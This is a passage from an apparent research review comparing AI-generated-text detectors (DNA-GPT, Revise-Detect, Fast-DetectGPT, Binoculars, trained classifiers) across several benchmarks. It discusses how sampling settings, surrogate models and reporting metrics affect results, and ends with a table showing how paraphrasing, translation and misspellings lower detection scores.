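| Fast-DetectGPT | GPT-J and GPT-Neo-2.7B, both open | 0.906 |
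| DNA-GPT | GPT-3.5 | 0.790 |

Estimating the missing probabilities improved detection. In a separate test with GPT-3.5, average AUROC was 0.963 with the constant-factor method and 0.931 when every token outside the returned list was assigned a probability of zero.

*Glimpse* was also faster than DNA-GPT, processing the three datasets in 462 seconds compared with 1,911, and the paper estimates that DNA-GPT costs about ten times as much. That estimate assumes that generated tokens cost twice as much as tokens read. If they cost five times as much, DNA-GPT would cost about 26 times as much as *Glimpse* for a 300-token passage, even if the API charged for DNA-GPT's prompt only once.

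The main obstacle is access. The *Glimpse* paper acknowledges that not every closed model has an API that returns probabilities for supplied text. OpenAI's chat API doesn't, so the method may not work with the newest models.

A better choice of open model may also remove the advantage. *Decoupling Content and Expression* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2025) found that Falcon-7B models worked much better for scoring than smaller models such as GPT-Neo-2.7B. With Falcon, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.862 on text written entirely by AI, compared with 0.849 for *Glimpse*. At a 5% false positive rate, Fast-DetectGPT caught 60% of these texts and *Glimpse* caught 58%. Ebrahimi and colleagues also found Fast-DetectGPT slightly ahead on their RAID sample, 0.787 to 0.764.

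## How far do these methods trail the alternatives in independent tests?

In most independent tests, DNA-GPT and Revise-Detect score a few points to about 20 points below the best detectors that use token probabilities. Classifiers trained on similar texts usually score higher still. The main exception is a 2026 benchmark in eight languages, where two revision-based detectors beat every probability method that needs no training.

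Four benchmarks allow a comparison. The oldest is DetectRL, from 2024. *DetectAnyLLM* (Fu, Guo and Li, 2025) introduced the MIRAGE benchmark and used it to test its own trained detector. *DETECTRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended DetectRL to more languages and newer source models. In June 2026, Ebrahimi and colleagues used their toolkit, DetectZoo, to rerun many detectors on texts from earlier papers.

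None of the teams that ran these tests developed DNA-GPT or Revise-Detect, but two of them included detectors of their own. DetectAnyLLM won on its developers' own benchmark, and GECScore, which did well in DETECTRL-X, comes from the group that built that benchmark.

| Test and measure | Source models | Continuation or revision | Best untrained probability method | Best trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
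| DetectRL, overall score | GPT-3.5 Turbo, PaLM 2, Claude Instant, Llama 2 | Revise-Detect 64.1; DNA-GPT 60.7 | Binoculars 79.6 | RoBERTa-base 93.0 |
| MIRAGE, generated text, AUROC | 17 models, 13 of them commercial | DNA-GPT 0.573 | Fast-DetectGPT 0.777 | DetectAnyLLM 0.953 |
| MIRAGE, polished text, AUROC | The same 17 | DNA-GPT 0.477 | Fast-DetectGPT 0.572 | DetectAnyLLM 0.930 |
| DETECTRL-X, F1 | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Max | GECScore 83.2; Revise-Detect 82.4 | Binoculars 75.9 | mDeBERTa, over 99.9 |
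| DetectZoo, news, AUROC | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, PaLM 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 | Revise-Detect 0.828 | Fast-DetectGPT 0.958 | OpenAI's RoBERTa-base 0.700 |
| DetectZoo, stories, AUROC | The same five | Revise-Detect 0.868 | Fast-DetectGPT 0.993 | OpenAI's RoBERTa-base 0.686 |

Revise-Detect trails the best untrained probability method by about 15 points in DetectRL and 13 in DetectZoo, but leads it by 6.5 in DETECTRL-X. The scores in the last column depend heavily on training data. The classifiers in DetectRL and DETECTRL-X were trained on texts like those in the test. DetectZoo used OpenAI's ready-made classifier, which was trained on GPT-2's writing and did worse than Revise-Detect.

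### DetectRL's ranking in 2024

Wu and colleagues built DetectRL from scientific abstracts, BBC news, short stories and Yelp reviews. They took 2,800 human texts of each kind, all from before ChatGPT, and had four models write matching texts at a temperature of 1. They then altered many of the machine texts, for example by paraphrasing them or adding spelling mistakes, so the benchmark is harder than a test on raw model output.

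GPT-4o mini generated the revisions for Revise-Detect and the continuations for DNA-GPT. It was not one of the four source models, so DNA-GPT ran without the model it was designed to query. Most of the probability methods also used a substitute, GPT-Neo-2.7B.

The overall score averages four AUROC figures and nine F1 scores. Revise-Detect trailed Binoculars by 15.5 points and the RoBERTa classifier by 28.9, while DNA-GPT trailed them by 18.9 and 32.3. Both text-only methods beat Fast-DetectGPT (55.3) and DetectGPT (29). However, log-rank (62.5) and log-likelihood (61.8) did slightly better than DNA-GPT, and they need just one pass through a small model.

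The gap was smaller on unaltered machine text, where DNA-GPT had an AUROC of 0.880 and Revise-Detect 0.869, seven to eight points below Binoculars at 0.949. Both text-only methods still scored below log-likelihood, the simplest alternative, which had 0.893.

Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the text. On Llama 2's texts, including the altered ones, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.966 and both text-only methods scored about 0.75. On Claude Instant's texts, Binoculars fell to 0.552 and Revise-Detect to 0.499, so they were close only because both were near chance. The RoBERTa classifier, which had trained on Claude Instant's writing, still ranked almost every pair of human and AI texts correctly.

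Some of DetectRL's published figures are inconsistent. The leaderboard lists an average F1 of 60.8 for Revise-Detect across the four kinds of text, but the separate scores in the same paper average 54.1. Using the lower figure would reduce Revise-Detect's overall score by about half a point and would not change its rank relative to Binoculars, DNA-GPT or Fast-DetectGPT.

Later tests support only part of this ranking. Fast-DetectGPT beat DNA-GPT on all three tasks in MIRAGE, and by 13 points on a sample of RAID in DetectZoo, so Fast-DetectGPT's poor result in DetectRL isn't a reliable way to judge how it compares with text-only methods. But it did badly again in DETECTRL-X, with an F1 of 54.2.

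### Generated and revised text in MIRAGE

For MIRAGE, Fu and colleagues collected human texts of 100 to 200 words from academic writing, comments, emails, news and websites. Each of the 17 source models wrote new texts from the first 30 tokens of human ones, polished human texts, and rewrote human texts without changing their meaning. The prompts also asked for a writing style chosen at random from a list of 16. Fu and colleagues removed line breaks from all the texts so that detectors could not rely on formatting.

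Each cell in the table gives AUROC, then the share of machine texts caught at a 5% false positive rate. A detector that flagged texts at random would catch 5%.

| Detector | Generated | Polished | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-GPT | 0.573; 7.8% | 0.477; 3.1% | 0.445; 2.5% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.777; 43.1% | 0.572; 11.9% | 0.546; 10.3% |
| ImBD | 0.860; 40.7% | 0.789; 27.3% | 0.783; 29.3% |
| DetectAnyLLM | 0.953; 77.7% | 0.930; 77.6% | 0.923; 77.8% |

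On generated text, DNA-GPT trailed Fast-DetectGPT by 20 points in AUROC and 35 points in detection rate. On polished and rewritten text, the AUROC gap was about 10 points, but Fast-DetectGPT itself was not much better than guessing. DNA-GPT caught fewer revised texts than random flagging would have.

Every method in the comparison except the ready-made RoBERTa classifiers used GPT-Neo-2.7B as its scoring model. DNA-GPT apparently compared each passage with the predictions of this small model from 2021, possibly using token probabilities. The results therefore don't show how well DNA-GPT would work with access to the source model. They are more informative about how well it works when someone can't identify or query the source model and runs DNA-GPT on an open substitute. Fast-DetectGPT was much better under the same conditions.

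The best score belongs to the detector that Fu and colleagues designed. DetectAnyLLM trains its scoring model to push Fast-DetectGPT's score, d(x), towards zero for human text and towards a high value for machine text. Training minimises:

|d(x_h)| + |γ − d(x_m)|

Here x_h is a human text, x_m is a machine text, and γ is the target score for machine text. Fu and colleagues set γ to 100. ImBD's training also keeps the model close to its original state, but Fu and colleagues dropped that restriction because a detector doesn't need to remain a good language model.

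DetectAnyLLM used the same training data and scoring model as ImBD, so its lead over ImBD comes largely from its new training objective. Replacing the scoring model GPT-Neo-2.7B with the much smaller but newer Qwen2-0.5B, trained the same way, improved detection of rewritten text when several source models rewrote the same human original. AUROC rose from 0.916 to 0.937, and the share of machine texts caught at a 5% false positive rate rose from 76% to 86%.

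ImBD had a higher AUROC than Fast-DetectGPT on generated text but caught slightly fewer machine texts at the 5% limit. On this task, ImBD's training would therefore not have helped a user who cannot tolerate many false accusations.

Fu and colleagues also tested the detectors on an older set of texts polished by GPT-4o. On news, DNA-GPT scored 0.497 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.629. On biomedical answers, DNA-GPT scored 0.315, which means it ranked more than two-thirds of the pairs the wrong way round, while Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.618.

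### Revise-Detect in DetectZoo

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested Revise-Detect on the news articles and stories from the GECScore paper. The size of its gap to Fast-DetectGPT varied widely with the source model:

| Source model | News: Revise-Detect; Fast-DetectGPT | Stories: Revise-Detect; Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.890; 0.947 | 0.886; 0.996 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.669; 0.926 | 0.784; 0.997 |
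| GPT-4o | 0.715; 0.924 | 0.833; 0.989 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.884; 0.993 | 0.862; 0.984 |
| Llama 3 | 0.980; 1.000 | 0.976; 1.000 |

Fast-DetectGPT outperformed Revise-Detect in all ten comparisons, by 2 points on Llama 3's news articles and by 26 on PaLM 2's. Plain log-likelihood also outperformed Revise-Detect, averaging 0.868 on news and 0.930 on stories.

On these news articles, Revise-Detect and Fast-DetectGPT scored almost the same in the GECScore paper. In DetectZoo, Revise-Detect scored slightly lower than it did there, and Fast-DetectGPT scored 11 points higher. On stories, Fast-DetectGPT scored far higher than Revise-Detect in both papers.

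DetectZoo's default rewriter is BART-large-CNN, a small model trained to summarise news, rather than ChatGPT. If Ebrahimi and colleagues used the default, the 13-point gap applies to Revise-Detect with a small rewriter, and a stronger one might narrow it. The toolkit's results for GECScore, which also used a small rewriter, were weak too, which is another reason not to assume that text-only detection always trails by 13 points.

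### DNA-GPT in DetectZoo

Ebrahimi and colleagues ran DNA-GPT on more sets of texts than Revise-Detect. One set comes from the ImBD paper and contains news articles from six source models: ChatGPT, GPT-4o and four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model performed four tasks. These are AUROC averages over the six models:

| Task | DNA-GPT | Fast-DetectGPT | ImBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate an article | 0.936 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
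| Expand a human text | 0.782 | 0.799 | 0.976 |
| Polish a human text | 0.629 | 0.666 | 0.971 |
| Rewrite a human text | 0.466 | 0.450 | 0.874 |

DNA-GPT stayed within four points of Fast-DetectGPT throughout and was slightly ahead on rewritten text, where both did worse than guessing. It trailed ImBD by 6 points on generated articles and by 41 on rewritten ones. A comparison with Fast-DetectGPT, an untrained detector, hides most of DNA-GPT's weakness on revised text because Fast-DetectGPT is weak there too.

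DNA-GPT trailed Fast-DetectGPT much more on articles from closed models, which are the main reason to want a text-only detector. On articles from ChatGPT and GPT-4o, DNA-GPT averaged 0.845 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.940. On articles from the four open models, the averages were 0.982 and 0.986. DNA-GPT might have done better with access to the two closed models, but the toolkit's description gives only the number of continuations (ten) and the truncation ratio (0.5), not the model that wrote the continuations or the score used to compare them.

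This was partly a replication because the texts came from the ImBD paper. Fast-DetectGPT and ImBD had almost exactly the same averages on generated and rewritten articles as in that paper. DNA-GPT scored four points higher than it had there on generated articles and nearly six points higher on rewritten ones.

The gap was wider on other polished texts. DNA-GPT averaged 0.726 on passages from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, and 0.835 on stories. Fast-DetectGPT scored about 0.08 higher on both. The averages printed in the DetectZoo paper are higher for both detectors because they leave out ChatGPT and GPT-4o.

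Another set contains news, stories and biomedical answers from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 3. DNA-GPT trailed Fast-DetectGPT by 6 points on ChatGPT's texts, 12 on GPT-4's and 9 on Claude 3's. It also trailed log-likelihood, by 3 to 6 points. DNA-GPT beat Fast-DetectGPT in one of the nine individual comparisons, scoring 0.710 to 0.690 on GPT-4's biomedical answers.

RAID mixes 11 source models, many kinds of text and attempts to evade detection. On DetectZoo's sample of RAID, DNA-GPT's AUROC was 0.653, compared with 0.787 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.739 for Binoculars. RADAR, a classifier trained to withstand paraphrasing, had the highest score at 0.826.

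Ebrahimi and colleagues also report the area under the precision–recall curve for RAID, which was above 0.95 for every detector, including two that ranked texts worse than chance. Scores that high suggest that nearly all of the sampled texts were machine-written, so even flagging texts at random would have given high precision. AUROC is the more useful measure here. DetectZoo's published comparisons of text detectors don't include detection rates at a low false positive rate.

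### DETECTRL-X and its eight languages

Text-only detectors achieve their best independent result in DETECTRL-X. Wu and colleagues collected human texts from before 2022 in English, German, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. The texts include academic writing, news, novels, Wikipedia articles, general web text and pages written to rank well in search engines. Including altered and shortened versions, the dataset has 3.46 million samples.

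The scores are macro-averaged F1, the average of the F1 for human texts and the F1 for machine texts. On a balanced test set, a detector that gives every text the same label scores about 33, whereas ordinary F1 could give it 66.7. The test texts in the table come from the same mix of languages, domains and source models as the training texts. One column uses a threshold that balances false positives and false negatives, and the other uses a threshold that aims for a false positive rate of 1%.

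| Detector | Balanced threshold | 1% false positive target |
|---|---|---|
| GECScore | 83.2 | 61.7 |
| Revise-Detect | 82.4 | 0.0 |
| Binoculars | 75.9 | 59.8 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 54.2 | 42.4 |
| XLM-RoBERTa classifier | 99.95 | 99.5 |
| mDeBERTa classifier | 99.96 | 99.5 |

XLM-RoBERTa and mDeBERTa, multilingual models similar to RoBERTa, outperformed the revision-based detectors by about 17 points at the balanced threshold and by much more at the strict one.

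If half the texts were machine-written and the real false positive rate was 1%, the strict scores correspond to detection rates of about 33% for GECScore, 30% for Binoculars and 9% for Fast-DetectGPT. The two classifiers caught practically all machine texts. GECScore led Binoculars by seven points at the balanced threshold, but it caught only about three more machine texts per hundred when false positives had to be rare.

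Revise-Detect's score of zero can't be a correct macro-average, because a detector that flagged nothing would still classify all human texts correctly and score about 33. The figure may be an ordinary F1 for machine texts, which would mean Revise-Detect caught none of them at the strict threshold. If the whole row uses ordinary F1, the 82.4 in that row isn't directly comparable with Binoculars' 75.9. GECScore's results don't have this problem, but its own developers ran the test.

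Wu and colleagues added a harder task, in which detectors had to label each text as human, machine, or human but revised by a language model. For the third category, Qwen-Max polished, expanded or condensed human texts. Giving every text the same label scores 16.7 on this task. GECScore and Revise-Detect scored 56.6 and 56.1, about 12 points more than Binoculars, while mDeBERTa scored 96.8. How much a rewriter changes a text therefore seems to provide some evidence of earlier revision that Binoculars misses, but far less than a classifier can learn from labelled examples.

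### A Raidar-style test without rivals

Roy and colleagues report 53% accuracy for their Raidar-style baseline on *New York Times* articles, but they give no other detector's results for comparison, so the gap can't be calculated.

The threshold also limited the accuracy the method could reach. Roy and colleagues had several models rewrite each article and recorded the largest edit distance for each. They set the threshold at the median of these largest distances across the training texts, without using the labels. An article counted as human if all its edit distances were above the threshold. If the rewriters made similar numbers of edits, this rule would label nearly half the articles human, although only one in seven was. Accuracy would then be only about 64%, even if every human article had larger edit distances than every AI-written one.

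### Trained classifiers on unfamiliar texts

The large lead of trained classifiers depends on suitable training data. Wu and colleagues tested this in DetectRL by training on text from one domain or one source model, then testing on all four domains or all four models. On their leaderboard, RoBERTa-base has an F1 of 83.0 across domains and 91.8 across source models. Binoculars scored 77.5 and 74.1, Revise-Detect 54.5 and 53.3, and DNA-GPT 51.5 and 47.1.

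Those averages include tests on the same kind of text used in training. The table gives the leaderboard's figures separately for familiar and unfamiliar texts. For untrained detectors, the training texts served only to set the threshold.

| Detector | Same domain | Other domains | Same source model | Other source models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 99.8 | 77.4 | 99.6 | 89.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 98.9 | 70.0 | 90.0 | 80.5 |
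| Binoculars | 78.3 | 77.2 | 74.8 | 73.9 |
| Revise-Detect | 60.8 | 52.4 | 53.7 | 53.1 |
| DNA-GPT | 55.8 | 50.1 | 51.1 | 45.8 |

RoBERTa-base lost 22 points on unfamiliar domains, which left it level with Binoculars. RoBERTa-large lost 29 points and fell behind Binoculars. Its score of 70.0 was barely better than the 66.7 for flagging every text. New source models lowered scores less than new domains did.

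The worst scores were far below the averages. RoBERTa-base scored 67.2 on reviews after training on news. It scored 62.9 on Claude Instant's texts after training on GPT-3.5 Turbo's, but 93.4 after training on PaLM 2's. Someone choosing training data would have had no obvious way to predict which source model would work better.

Even with these failures, the other detectors were not outperformed by the text-only methods. Revise-Detect and DNA-GPT both scored below 66.7 even in familiar domains, and their AUROC across the four domains was also poor, at around 0.65 to 0.67. Like them, Binoculars needed labelled texts only to set its threshold.

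In DETECTRL-X, the classifiers performed better on new domains. On the binary task, mDeBERTa's score fell from 99.96 to 96.0 at the balanced threshold and from 99.5 to 90.9 at the strict one. XLM-RoBERTa's fell to 94.8 and 85.0. Both remained well ahead of GECScore, which scored 81.7 and 66.2 on the same test.

XLM-RoBERTa and mDeBERTa did worse when they also had to recognise human writing that a model had revised. At the strict threshold, XLM-RoBERTa's score on this task fell from 93.0 in familiar domains to 50.5 in unfamiliar ones, almost the same as GECScore's 50.3, and mDeBERTa's fell from 95.8 to 61.5.

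Ready-made classifiers can fail because both the subjects and the source models may be new to them. In MIRAGE, OpenAI's two RoBERTa detectors had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.56 on generated, polished and rewritten text. On generated text, the better of the two caught 12.5% of samples at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 7.8% for DNA-GPT and 43.1% for Fast-DetectGPT.

Testing on a single subject can be misleading. In DetectZoo, RADAR's AUROC was 0.995 on Claude 3's news articles but 0.522 on the same model's biomedical answers, where DNA-GPT scored 0.816 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.904.

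## Why do studies disagree about the size of the gap?

The gap between text-only detectors and their rivals depends heavily on how researchers set up the test. DNA-GPT can trail Fast-DetectGPT by 2 points or by 40 on text from the same model, depending only on how that model samples its words. The gap also depends on which models the detectors use, what kind of text is tested and how the scores are reported.

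### Sampling settings

Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, took 2,000 human texts from RAID and had Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, write 37 counterparts to each from the same prompt. One counterpart used plain sampling, and the other 36 covered six values for each of six settings, including temperature, top-p and a repetition penalty, which makes a word less likely if it has already appeared.

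The table gives AUROC for three detectors, all of which could use the source model. DNA-GPT used Llama-3.2-3B to write the continuations at a temperature of 0.7 and computed its score by counting shared n-grams. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars used the same model together with its instruction-trained version.

| Setting of the source model | DNA-GPT | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
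| Top-p 0.3 | 0.936 | 0.953 | 0.994 |
| Top-p 0.7 | 0.696 | 0.960 | 0.998 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 0.489 | 0.890 | 0.973 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.947 | 0.993 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.490 | 0.873 | 0.945 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.169 | 0.369 | 0.020 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 0.009 | 0.167 | 0.002 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 0.205 | 0.444 | 0.071 |

An AUROC of 0.009 means that DNA-GPT gave the human text the more machine-like score in about 99% of pairs. At a temperature of 1.3, the model wrote nonsense with a perplexity of over 14,000, compared with about 14 for the human texts. The human texts probably scored as more machine-like because they contained more ordinary phrases that a continuation might repeat.

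People are unlikely to submit nonsense, so the results at a temperature of 0.9 or a top-p of 0.9 matter more. Dubois and colleagues note that text generated at a temperature of 0.9, or with top-p close to 1, could pass for human writing. On this text, DNA-GPT did no better than guessing, while Fast-DetectGPT scored close to 0.9.

DNA-GPT's best scores came from repetitive text. In an example generated at a temperature of 0.5, the model wrote a scientific abstract, repeated the prompt and then began the same abstract again. If a passage starts repeating before the point where DNA-GPT cuts it, a continuation can match the removed ending by repeating the opening.

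Dubois and colleagues think DNA-GPT did poorly because their test was too far from DNA-GPT's intended use, which they describe as detecting ChatGPT's text with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Their test used Llama-3.2-3B, which is much smaller and has no chat training. That can't be the whole explanation, because DNA-GPT's developers reported AUROCs of about 0.9 on two other open models without chat training. Raising the temperature of the continuations to 1 didn't solve the problem, since it usually changed AUROC by only a few points.

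DNA-GPT works better on text generated at low temperature and low top-p. Its developers mostly used a temperature of 0.7, whereas DetectRL generated its machine texts at 1, which may be one reason DNA-GPT did so much worse there.

Repetition penalties can also make probability methods much less accurate. RAID includes texts generated with a penalty of 1.2. *WAVEDETECT* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a trained detector, reports that the penalty lowered Binoculars' AUROC on sampled text from 0.893 to 0.461 and Fast-DetectGPT's from 0.825 to 0.419. A detector's average on RAID therefore depends on how many such texts the sample contains. This affects DetectZoo's comparison on RAID, but it is unclear which kind of method it favors, because the penalty also hurt DNA-GPT in the tests by Dubois and colleagues.

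Trained classifiers are also sensitive to sampling settings. A RoBERTa classifier trained on text from temperatures below 1 was right only 63% of the time on text from temperatures above 1. Training on a mixture of all the settings raised accuracy to at least 95% on every setting. But when Dubois and colleagues replaced the human test texts with news articles from another source, average accuracy fell to 72%.

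### Whether DNA-GPT can query the source model

The survey by Yang and colleagues classifies DNA-GPT as a method for text whose source model is known. DetectRL and MIRAGE both ran it with models other than the source, which puts it at a disadvantage. It was less accurate with such a surrogate in its developers' tests.

By contrast, when Koike and colleagues used DNA-GPT as a baseline, they gave it the original prompt and set the temperature to the value used for the passage. A teacher with a suspicious essay doesn't know the temperature and usually doesn't know the exact prompt, so this setup is a best case for DNA-GPT.

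Access to the source model does not close the gap, however. Bao, Zhao and colleagues tested DNA-GPT on news, Wikipedia passages and stories from five open models, using the source model for detection in each case. DNA-GPT averaged 0.851, below Fast-DetectGPT (0.989), log-rank (0.899) and log-likelihood (0.868). It scored 0.783 on GPT-NeoX-20B's text, whereas DNA-GPT's developers had reported 0.90 to 0.98 for that model on other texts.

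Bao, Zhao and colleagues list DNA-GPT among the white-box methods, so their figure of 0.851 may come from the version that uses probabilities. If so, a lack of access to probabilities can't explain DNA-GPT's 14-point deficit.

Among the probability methods, using a surrogate model hurts DetectGPT much more than Fast-DetectGPT. If we exclude the source models that also served as surrogates, the results of Bao, Zhao and colleagues show a drop of 10 points for DetectGPT and 3 for Fast-DetectGPT. A benchmark that hides the source model can therefore make DNA-GPT look much worse than Fast-DetectGPT but similar to DetectGPT.

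### The surrogate behind the rival's score

Two papers that report results for "Fast-DetectGPT" can be testing different detectors, because the method works with many pairs of models. Jiang and colleagues report that the original paper used GPT-J and GPT-Neo-2.7B, and that the software's web page now lists two versions of Llama-3-8B as a better choice. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses two versions of Falcon-7B.

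Bao, Ren and colleagues' EchoPrompt paper tested both Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars on the same texts with seven model pairs, each made up of a base model and its instruction-trained version. The table gives AUROC for six of the pairs.

| Scoring models | DetectRL, four domains: Fast-DetectGPT; Binoculars | RAID: Fast-DetectGPT; Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.660; 0.650 | 0.775; 0.773 |
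| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.678; 0.663 | 0.763; 0.761 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.828; 0.839 | 0.848; 0.850 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.852; 0.859 | 0.827; 0.829 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.908; 0.919 | 0.837; 0.840 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.914; 0.919 | 0.837; 0.837 |

On DetectRL, changing the models moved both detectors by more than 25 points, more than most published gaps between text-only and probability methods. In the original benchmark, Revise-Detect and DNA-GPT had AUROCs of about 0.65 to 0.67 across the four domains. Binoculars would be level with them if it used Qwen2.5-1.5B, but about 25 points ahead with Llama-3-8B. The comparison is approximate because Bao, Ren and colleagues removed duplicate texts.

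Most probability methods in the original benchmark used GPT-Neo-2.7B, which probably explains much of Fast-DetectGPT's poor result there. The original Revise-Detect paper used GPT-2-medium for the rival methods, which may also have helped Revise-Detect.

A newer or larger surrogate model isn't always better. Llama-3.2-1B beat Falcon-7B on DetectRL with about a seventh of the parameters, but was slightly worse on RAID. The Qwen models are newer than Falcon and did worse on both. One possible reason is that the two models in a pair need to make similar predictions. Dubois and colleagues found that detection worsened across their sampling settings as the two models' predictions diverged, with correlations of −0.85 for Binoculars and −0.90 for Fast-DetectGPT. They did not test whether this also explains differences between surrogates.

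Tufts, Zhao and Li (2024), in *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, found that changing the surrogate made little difference to AUROC, though the detection rates of Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars at a 1% false positive rate changed more with GPT-2-medium. This is weak evidence that the surrogate doesn't matter, because they tried only three surrogates and used the same model for both of the models in Binoculars. They acknowledge that this was unfair to Binoculars, and Hans and colleagues had already found that two identical models work less well than a base model and its instruction-trained version.

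Searching for the best pair of scoring models can exaggerate the lead of probability methods. *MOSAIC* (2024), a paper on combining several such models, warns that the best pair may change with the dataset used to choose it. A teacher has to choose a pair before knowing which would work best on the next essay, so a fair comparison would fix the pair in advance.

### Short texts and unequal lengths

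Short passages give every detector less evidence. On DetectRL texts, Bao, Ren and colleagues found that EchoPrompt's average AUROC rose from 0.758 for passages of up to 40 words to 0.931 for 81 to 120 words and 0.989 for 321 to 360 words. The other detectors in this test also performed poorly on short texts, but they all use token probabilities.

Short passages may put DNA-GPT at a greater disadvantage because it uses only the ending for comparison. If it cuts a 120-word passage in half, it has 60 words to compare, while Fast-DetectGPT can use all 120. MIRAGE's texts had only 100 to 200 words, so its results may understate how well DNA-GPT works on longer essays. GECScore's original tests used passages of at least 300 words, so its high scores are hard to compare with MIRAGE's.

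Human and machine texts in the same dataset can also differ in length. In the tests by Tufts and colleagues, human abstracts averaged 2,082 tokens and machine abstracts 428. Human summaries were shorter than machine summaries, averaging 191 tokens compared with 410. Tufts and colleagues expected the longer human texts to improve detection at a low false positive rate, because longer human writing is easier to recognise as human.

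Unequal lengths may help revision-based detectors in particular, as they may have done for Revise-Detect on the summaries of government reports.

### Generated text and revised human text

Probability methods work much better when a model writes a passage from scratch than when it revises human writing. Tufts and colleagues asked models to improve the clarity and professionalism of human texts. Detectors that had done well on generated text caught notably fewer of these revisions at a 1% false positive rate. Asking a model to sound as human as possible had little effect on detection.

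DNA-GPT can look better relative to Fast-DetectGPT on a benchmark of revised text, as it did on MIRAGE, but only because the accuracy of both falls closer to chance. The gap between DNA-GPT and trained detectors such as ImBD was wider on revised text.

Researchers also have to decide whether polished human writing counts as machine text. Tufts and colleagues point out that a model adds no new ideas when it only makes a text more readable. Suppose a person writes a report, a model polishes it, and a revision-based detector flags it as machine-written because it finds little left to change. That result is correct if the benchmark labels the report as machine-written, but a false alarm if the label is human. In one DETECTRL-X task, Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by giving revised human text its own label.

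### Reversing scores below 0.5

If a detector ranks texts backwards, researchers can reverse its scores, which turns an AUROC of 0.2 into 0.8. This is reasonable if they choose the direction before the test, but choosing it afterwards for each set of texts makes weak detectors look better than they are.

In tests by Dubois and colleagues, DNA-GPT scored 0.869 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.169 at 1.1. Reversing only the second result would give 0.831 and make the detector seem to work well at both temperatures, but a user who doesn't know the temperature can't tell when to reverse the result. For Binoculars, they suggest adding a second threshold to flag unusually high scores as well as unusually low ones. This rule could be applied to every text without knowing the temperature.

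Reversal can also change a ranking. On rewritten text in MIRAGE, DNA-GPT scored 0.445 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.546. Reversing DNA-GPT's scores would raise its result to 0.555, slightly above Fast-DetectGPT's, although neither detector would be very useful.

It isn't always clear whether a paper has reversed a detector's score when its AUROC falls below 0.5. The lowest AUROC in the tables by Bao, Ren and colleagues is 0.504, even though they tested several weak detectors on altered text. For entropy on DetectRL's texts from unusual prompts, they report between 0.84 and 0.95, while the original benchmark reports 0.289 on one such set. Different scoring models may explain part of the difference. But the two papers may also differ on whether high or low entropy indicates machine text, and that alone would turn 0.289 into 0.711. The same question applies to Learn-to-Distance, whose tables contain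 almost no scores below 0.5.

### Which measure the paper reports

A small gap in AUROC can hide a large gap in detection rates. On their RAID test set, Liu, Qin and colleagues found the following:

| Detector | AUROC | Machine texts caught at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.841 | 35.8% |
| RADAR | 0.828 | 0.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.767 | 0.4% |

RADAR was only one point behind Binoculars in AUROC but caught almost no machine text at this strict limit on false accusations. A text-only detector reported to be within a few points of Binoculars in AUROC may therefore still catch far fewer machine texts when false accusations have to be rare.

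Tufts and colleagues found a similar difference at a 1% false positive rate. Log-rank had an AUROC of 0.776 and caught 9% of machine texts, while Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.841 and caught 49%. Across their tests, AUROC was most closely related to detection rates at false positive rates of 40% to 60%, which no school or publisher would accept.

Text-only methods usually compare less well under strict limits, as DNA-GPT did on MIRAGE's generated text. But the gap also depends on which detector they are compared with. On the RAID texts in the table, Fast-DetectGPT caught so little at the strict limit that even a weak text-only detector might have matched it.

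Relative gains, like those reported for Learn-to-Distance, can make very different improvements look the same. Bao, Zhao and colleagues report that Fast-DetectGPT improved on DetectGPT by about 75% both with and without access to the source model. With access, AUROC rose by only 3 points. On text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, where both methods used surrogates, it rose by 21 points, from 0.723 to 0.934.

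## What happens with disguised text, and with people's own writing?

Text-only detectors can miss machine text that someone has altered and flag human writing that is unusually polished. Both errors happen because these detectors rely on wording, which people and software can change without changing who wrote the text.

### Altered machine text

For *DetectRL*, Wu and colleagues altered machine texts in several ways and tested each alteration separately. The table gives AUROC and includes Binoculars for comparison.

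| Change to the machine text | DNA-GPT | Revise-Detect | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.880 | 0.869 | 0.949 |
| Prompt includes human-written examples | 0.875 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Prompt contrasts human and machine examples | 0.847 | 0.814 | 0.889 |
| Rewritten by DIPPER, a paraphrasing model | 0.883 | 0.940 | 0.966 |
| Polished by a language model | 0.773 | 0.842 | 0.850 |
| Translated into Chinese and back | 0.288 | 0.204 | 0.582 |
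| Misspellings | 0.354 | 0.418 | 0.757 |
| Synonyms | 0.414 | 0.678 | 0.731 |
| Misspellings and synonyms | 0.455 | 0.345 | 0.796 |
| Human sentences replace a quarter of the text | 0.663 | 0.764 | 0.862 |

Asking the model to imitate human writing made little difference. DIPPER's paraphrases were slightly easier to detect than the originals, perhaps because DIPPER is also a language model. Translation and misspellings made detection much harder, and both text-only methods scored below 0.5, which means they usually rated the altered machine texts as more human than the real human texts.

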